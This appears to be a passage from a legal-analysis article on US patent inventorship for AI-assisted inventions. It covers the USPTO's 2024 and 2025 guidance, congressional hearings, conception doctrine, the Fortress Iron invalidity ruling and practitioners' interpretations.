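IPKat doubted that Abbott's problem would arise often. In July 2024 it argued that the AI systems best able to solve commercially important problems were those people had designed for a specific problem. They also needed creative prompting or data processing, and human intelligence to put the output to use. At some stage, a person would therefore have contributed enough to be named as an inventor. If purely AI-derived inventions did become normal in a field, IPKat thought each would probably be worth too little to justify a monopoly. It made an exception for artificial general intelligence.

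Landau likewise wrote that, in the experience of CCIA's members, AI could not yet propose a patentable idea without a significant human contribution. AIPLA had taken the same position in 2023, contrary to FICPI's view that AI could already supply the inventive part.

Evidence from 2026 favours FICPI. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by one model, GPT-6.2, showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised models, which are also AI, helped supply sequences and choose candidates. IPKat's point about systems built for a specific problem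 looks weaker than it did in 2024.

Such a protein may still have a human inventor. Choosing the targets amounted to choosing a problem, which was not conception under the 2024 guidance. A patent lawyer could make a better case for whoever tested the proteins. About nine in ten designs failed, so the experiments taught people something they could not have learned from the model's output, and the guidance allowed that a successful experiment might sometimes be enough for inventorship.

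*AI Is Inventing Molecules*, a 2026 Sterne Kessler article, treats that kind of argument as a legal fiction. It warns that patents on such molecules may name the wrong inventors, with no way to correct them.

What AI can do and what the law should reward are separate questions. Better AI strengthens Abbott's claim that inventions without inventors exist, but it also makes inventing cheaper, which weakens the case for rewarding it with a monopoly. Clinical trials remain expensive, so there is still a case for protecting new drugs, but that case rests on the investment in testing, and patents are only one way to protect it.

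### The 2024 House hearing and Congress since

The House subcommittee on intellectual property held a hearing on AI-assisted inventions and creative works on 10 April 2024, two months after the guidance came out. Its chairman, Darrell Issa, opened by raising a concern similar to Abbott's, that refusing all protection to AI output could dismantle a system that had made the country uniquely innovative. Two of the four witnesses addressed patents rather than copyright: Landau and Claire Laporte, a former head of intellectual property at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

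Laporte asked the USPTO to rescind the guidance, for nearly the opposite of Abbott's reason. She saw "absolutely no chance" that anyone could get a biological invention just by prompting an AI system, and she was dismissive of Thaler's claims. She worried about human inventors. She said that the guidance did not define AI, and that every patent lawsuit would now include a fight over which tools the inventors had used. An invention made with AI might be unpatentable, she said, even if the same invention would be patentable when made in an "old-timey way."

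She gave the example of antibodies, which companies have traditionally found by injecting a mouse with a target substance and screening the antibodies it produces. Under the guidance, she suggested, applicants might have to disclose that the mouse had played an inventive role. The guidance did not require this, but the comparison is still awkward for the USPTO. If choosing the target and screening the mouse's antibodies makes people inventors, it is not clear why someone who screens proteins generated by an AI model should have to prove more.

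Landau said in his written answers that critics had misread the guidance. He said the USPTO would investigate only in cases like Thaler's, where the applicant had publicly declared that a machine was the inventor.

None of the witnesses asked for new legislation. Representative Jerrold Nadler said they were "essentially, advising us to do nothing", and Issa added that they might also like Congress to undo what the agency had done. The USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance itself in November 2025, but the 2025 guidance still recognises only human inventors, so Abbott's objection applies to it as well.

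Congress has not changed the law of inventorship. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's list of bills, *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), runs to 12 August 2026 and includes none on AI inventorship, though one bill would speed up the examination of patents involving AI. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service told legislators that they could amend the rules on inventorship or wait to see how the guidance worked. The subject seems to have a low priority. In a November speech about what Congress should settle, Coke Morgan Stewart, a former acting director of the USPTO, named what can be patented, the procedures for challenging patents, and the remedies for infringement (Stewart, *IP at a Crossroads*, 2026).

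Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* proposes amending the Patent Act to replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, repeal the section that requires applicants to identify inventors, and let any legal or equitable owner of an invention file. Abbott would name the machine as the inventor, whereas this proposal would not require applicants to name any inventor. That change would also have saved Fortress Iron's patents. But ownership of a US patent now begins with the inventors, so without a requirement to identify them, Congress would have to decide whether an AI-generated invention belongs first to the system's owner, developer or user.

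## The argument over conception and the withdrawal of the guidance, 2024 to 2026

Abbott complained that the 2024 guidance protected too little. Other lawyers objected that it allowed patents without a legal basis, because a person working alone must conceive the whole invention, not just contribute significantly to it. In November 2025 the USPTO dropped the significant-contribution test for people working alone and went back to requiring conception. Lawyers disagree about whether the change made patents harder or easier to get.

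### The case for complete conception

Crouch (2024) raised the objection in *Joint Inventorship*, published on the patent-law blog Patently-O in the same month as the guidance. He wrote that the USPTO's approach was "not fully grounded in the law" because it allowed patents on inventions that no human, or group of humans, had fully conceived.

A significant contribution is enough for a joint inventor because the other inventors supply the rest. If one chemist thinks of a molecule and another thinks of a coating that carries it to the right organ, they have conceived the coated drug together, though neither has conceived all of it alone. The Patent Act defines the inventor of a joint invention as "the individuals collectively" who invented it, and Lourie relied on those words in *Fortress Iron*. If an AI system supplies the molecule instead, the second chemist has contributed as much as before,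 but no human has conceived the molecule.

Crouch thought the guidance balanced the competing interests reasonably. He expected at least one person to pass the test in the vast majority of cases, since people still managed their AI systems closely. But he worried that the USPTO had not explained why a significant contribution was enough, which left opponents free to argue that the agency had gone beyond the statute. He was unsure who would have standing to argue this. An accused infringer is the obvious candidate, because a defendant can challenge a patent's validity whatever standard the examiner applied.

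Another Patently-O essay, *The USPTO's AI Inventorship Guidance: A Legally Problematic Half-Measure*, was more critical. It argued that the new standard contradicted the requirement of complete human conception, so courts could later invalidate patents granted for inventions made with substantial help from AI. Lawyers at K&L Gates also doubted that companies could rely on the guidance. Summerfield and Valente (2024), in *New USPTO Guidelines On AI-Assisted Inventions Leave Many Questions Unanswered*, thought it offered little certainty beyond what recent court decisions already provided.

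Other practitioners objected to the use of the Pannu factors as the test. Applying them to one person and an AI system meant, in effect, measuring the contribution of something that could not be an inventor. Filewrapper's *USPTO's 2025 Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* said this risked "a logical paradox". Some practitioners also feared that examiners would start rejecting applications in which AI had been only a tool.

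### IPO's objection to the third principle

The Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO) accepted the significant-contribution test and objected only to the statement in the guidance's third principle that someone who merely recognised an AI system's output as an invention was "not necessarily an inventor".

IPO wanted the USPTO to apply the usual test of conception here too. It cited *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories*, a 1994 Federal Circuit decision about the AIDS drug AZT. Under that decision, the inventor's idea must be definite and permanent enough for a skilled person to understand the invention. IPO argued that how the inventor arrived at the idea should not matter, and quoted the same sentence of section 103 that Abbott relies on.

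IPO's argument from section 103 is no stronger than Abbott's, since the Federal Circuit has confined the sentence it relies on to obviousness. The argument from *Burroughs Wellcome* is better but incomplete. Courts define conception as the *formation* of the idea in the inventor's mind. An engineer who listens to a colleague describe a finished machine has a definite idea of it but did not invent it. IPO did not explain why the result should differ when the description comes from an AI system. The engineer would not be taking credit from another person in that case, which may be a reason to let her have the patent, but it does not show that she conceived the machine.

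Crouch and IPO both appealed to conception, but Crouch's argument could defeat patents that the guidance allowed, while IPO's could save patents that the guidance would probably have refused.

In its *Comments in Response to Request for Information* (2025), written in March for the White House's AI Action Plan, the Intellectual Property Owners Association asked the USPTO to keep monitoring AI inventorship, seeking comments, providing guidance and training its staff on the subject. It did not ask the agency to withdraw the inventorship guidance.

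### The 2025 guidance

By then the Trump administration had ordered agencies to review inherited AI policies and revise them to promote American leadership in AI. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) described the new guidance as carrying out that order and called the withdrawn text "Biden-era guidance". The notice that John Squires signed does not mention the order and gives only a legal reason for the change.

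The USPTO reasoned that an AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor, so when one person works with AI there is "no joint inventorship question to analyze". The Pannu factors still apply when two or more people work together, with or without AI.

For a person working alone, conception is the only question, and the standard is the same as for any other invention. The USPTO asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning all the elements that the claim lists. An inventor should also be able to describe the invention in detail, because otherwise she cannot later prove that she had a complete picture of it.

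The notice compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases. It relies on older cases that let inventors use the "services, ideas, and aid of others" without sharing the credit. In the oldest, an 1853 decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph, the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from conversation with experts.

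The comparison is least helpful for the inventions people argue about. A microscope does not propose a design for a transaxle, but the USPTO conceded that AI systems may "generate ideas". It then described them as tools used by "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", although an examiner or a judge would have to decide whether a human had conceived it. Morse's case does not settle that question either, because in the court's view he acted on what the experts told him and did not receive a finished telegraph from them.

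The new guidance takes up two pages of the *Federal Register*. It has no guiding principles or worked examples, and it does not discuss what applicants must disclose. It keeps the presumption that the people named on an application are the inventors, but examiners must reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. Applicants who file abroad first cannot keep the earlier filing date in the United States if the foreign application names only an AI system as the inventor. If it names a person and an AI system, the American application must list only the person.

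### One invention under both texts

Suppose a researcher working alone wants to design a household filter that removes lead from water. Her patent claim has three elements: a porous ceramic core (A), a coating that binds lead (B), and a valve that closes when the coating is used up (C). An AI system proposed the core and the coating, and she thought of the valve.

If A and B came from a textbook and the AI system only found them, she is the inventor of the combination. Inventors routinely build on known parts, and nobody expects them to have thought of each one. The difficulty arises when the AI system's pairing of core and coating is new.

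Under the 2024 guidance, she would have to satisfy the Pannu factors. Her valve would probably count as a significant contribution if it solved a real problem, such as families drinking from a filter that had stopped working, even though the AI system had supplied two of the three elements. A standard valve from a catalogue probably would not, for the same reason that Morgan's steel casing did not make him an inventor of the transaxle. She could not have patented the core and coating alone, because she contributed nothing to them.

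The 2025 guidance supports two answers. On a strict reading, conceiving an invention means forming the idea of the whole invention, except what was already known. The researcher formed only the idea of the valve, and nobody else formed the idea of pairing the core with the coating, so the claim has no inventor. This reading adopts Crouch's objection as a rule, and it would deny the researcher a patent that the 2024 guidance probably allowed.

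On a looser reading, she only needs to have the complete filter in mind. By the time she adds the valve, she knows all three elements and can describe them in detail. The AI system gave her ideas, as a book or an expert might have. She passes, and even a standard valve might be enough, because nobody has to weigh its significance against the rest of the filter.

If the AI system proposes all three elements and she only recognises that the filter would be valuable, she would probably not qualify as an inventor under the 2024 guidance, unless the filter's value was hard to see or she did something more, such as a successful experiment. She would certainly not qualify on the strict reading of the 2025 guidance. On the looser reading, she could qualify simply by understanding what she had read, which is close to what IPO's argument implied, and hardly any AI-generated invention would then lack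 a human inventor.

The USPTO's passage about plants is evidence against going that far. It says that to patent a new plant variety, an inventor must have contributed to creating the plant, in addition to appreciating that it is unique and reproducing it, even if the variety was developed with AI. But this rule comes from a section of the Patent Act that covers only plants, so it may not apply to a water filter.

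The strict reading fits the definition of conception better, since that concerns forming an idea and not only having one. The USPTO probably did not intend this reading, though, because it would make many AI-assisted inventions harder to patent, and the agency was under orders to promote American AI. The comparison with laboratory equipment suggests that the agency wanted a more permissive standard for people who add an element of their own. The text does not specify which reading examiners should follow, and it has no worked examples for them to compare with their cases.

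### How lawyers read the change

Some firms told clients that little had changed. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* described the agency as relying entirely on existing law, with no special rules for AI. Holland & Knight (2026) still said the critical question was whether one or more people had made "a significant contribution to the invention's conception". The USPTO had just withdrawn that standard for a person working alone, and the 2025 guidance applies a significant-contribution test only when several people may be joint inventors.

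Others thought patents had become easier to get. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* described "a lower threshold", under which directing an AI system, selecting from its outputs or interpreting them might be enough. The guidance does not expressly lower any threshold, so this reading depends on its comparison of AI with tools. Cooley likewise called the withdrawn test "heightened", although Crouch had objected that it demanded too little of a person working alone. Jones Day saw signs of "a pro-patent, pro-AI landscape".

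Vorys' *AI, Inventorship, and the USPTO's New Guidance* took a third view, telling companies that the USPTO would not challenge human inventorship as long as an application properly named a human. This goes further than the new guidance, which says only that the USPTO "generally" presumes the named inventors to be correct, as it did in 2024. The prediction is probably right, because examiners rarely asked about inventorship even when they had instructions on when to do so.

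*USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, from AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists, pointed out that the guidance gives a company no way to apply in its own name if it admits it has no human inventor.

### The defence that no human conceived the invention

Neither guidance binds the courts, and *Thaler* left open whether people who invent with the help of AI can get patents. As of mid-November 2026, judges had not addressed the USPTO's treatment of AI as a tool, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody. The report cited legal experts who expect accused infringers to often argue that a patent is invalid because no human invented what it claims.

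*Fortress Iron* strengthens that defence, although the opinion does not discuss AI. Section 256 of the Patent Act protects a patent that omits an inventor, or wrongly names someone as one, if the owner can correct the error. Lourie therefore held that a patent is invalid if the owner cannot correct the error. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) applied this to a patent that names people as inventors of something conceived entirely by AI. Correcting the patent would require removing the named people, and nobody could replace them. The firm advised accused infringers to consider the defence and seek evidence of how inventors had used AI. It suggested that patent owners review their existing patents for the same problem.

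In Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*, filed in May 2026, the company's lawyers reported that they had found the missing co-inventor after the ruling and had asked the USPTO to add his name. The agency had not yet granted the request. A company whose invention came wholly from an AI system would have no such person to find. The lawyers also argued that the co-inventor had no remaining rights in the patents, and that the ruling gave every co-inventor a "de facto kill switch" over a patent, even after signing away all rights to it.

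The Taiwanese report concluded from the case that a single claim without a human inventor could act as a "poison pill" and invalidate the whole patent. The opinion does not go that far. Lourie held two entire patents invalid because they left out a human co-inventor, and he did not consider the claims one by one. If a researcher invented nine claims and an AI system produced the tenth, a patent naming only her would list the inventors correctly, though the tenth claim would be open to challenge. A defendant could still make the poison-pill argument, since Lourie described the patent, not the claim, as invalid.

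Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* considered what would follow if a court accepted an AI system as a joint inventor. The patent would be invalid because it omitted an inventor whom nobody could lawfully add. This should discourage patent owners from exaggerating what their AI systems did. But it is a weak argument for defendants, because under *Thaler* an AI system is not an inventor, so leaving it off a patent omits no one. A defendant in the water-filter case would do better to raise the complete-conception objection and argue that no human conceived the core and coating.

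### Proof, and the price of uncertainty

A defendant who makes this argument must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, because the law presumes a granted patent valid. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) pointed out that poor records can therefore protect the owner, because a file that does not show who conceived the invention gives the defendant no proof that the named inventor did not.

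Even full records of prompts and answers may not help a patent owner prove conception. A prompt that asks for "a mechanism that resists rotation during installation" proves that an engineer knew the problem, and the AI system's answer proves that she received a solution, but neither proves that she conceived it. The better evidence, in IPWatchdog's view, is her explanation of why one of the system's proposals would work and the others would not. Companies tend to lose this evidence because they keep only the design they chose. The article recommends keeping the rejected options with the reasons for rejecting them, along with a dated statement in which the inventor describes the solution and what the AI system contributed.

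Such an explanation would help the owner most under the looser reading of conception, because under the strict reading an engineer who chose the best of ten finished designs, even for good reasons, did not form the idea of any of them.

Outsiders can rarely tell who conceived an invention. Sterne Kessler lawyers who wrote about published molecules that AI had helped to design declined to say who the proper inventors were, because they lacked the full facts and the researchers' testimony. In a lawsuit, both sides can get that testimony. Mondaq's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* advised litigators to question inventors about how they had directed the AI system and how they had selected or modified its output. It also suggested citing the 2025 guidance against defendants who demand stricter scrutiny of AI-assisted inventions. That argument may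 persuade a judge, but a defendant who argues that an inventor must have conceived the complete invention is asking for the ordinary standard, which the guidance endorses.

Uncertainty about inventorship can cost a company money even without a lawsuit. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argued that those who value AI-assisted inventions should price this uncertainty as a separate risk. The presumption of validity helps an owner in court, but a buyer or licensee does not have to accept it. They can ask the owner to show who conceived the invention, and pay less or decline the deal if the records do not establish this.
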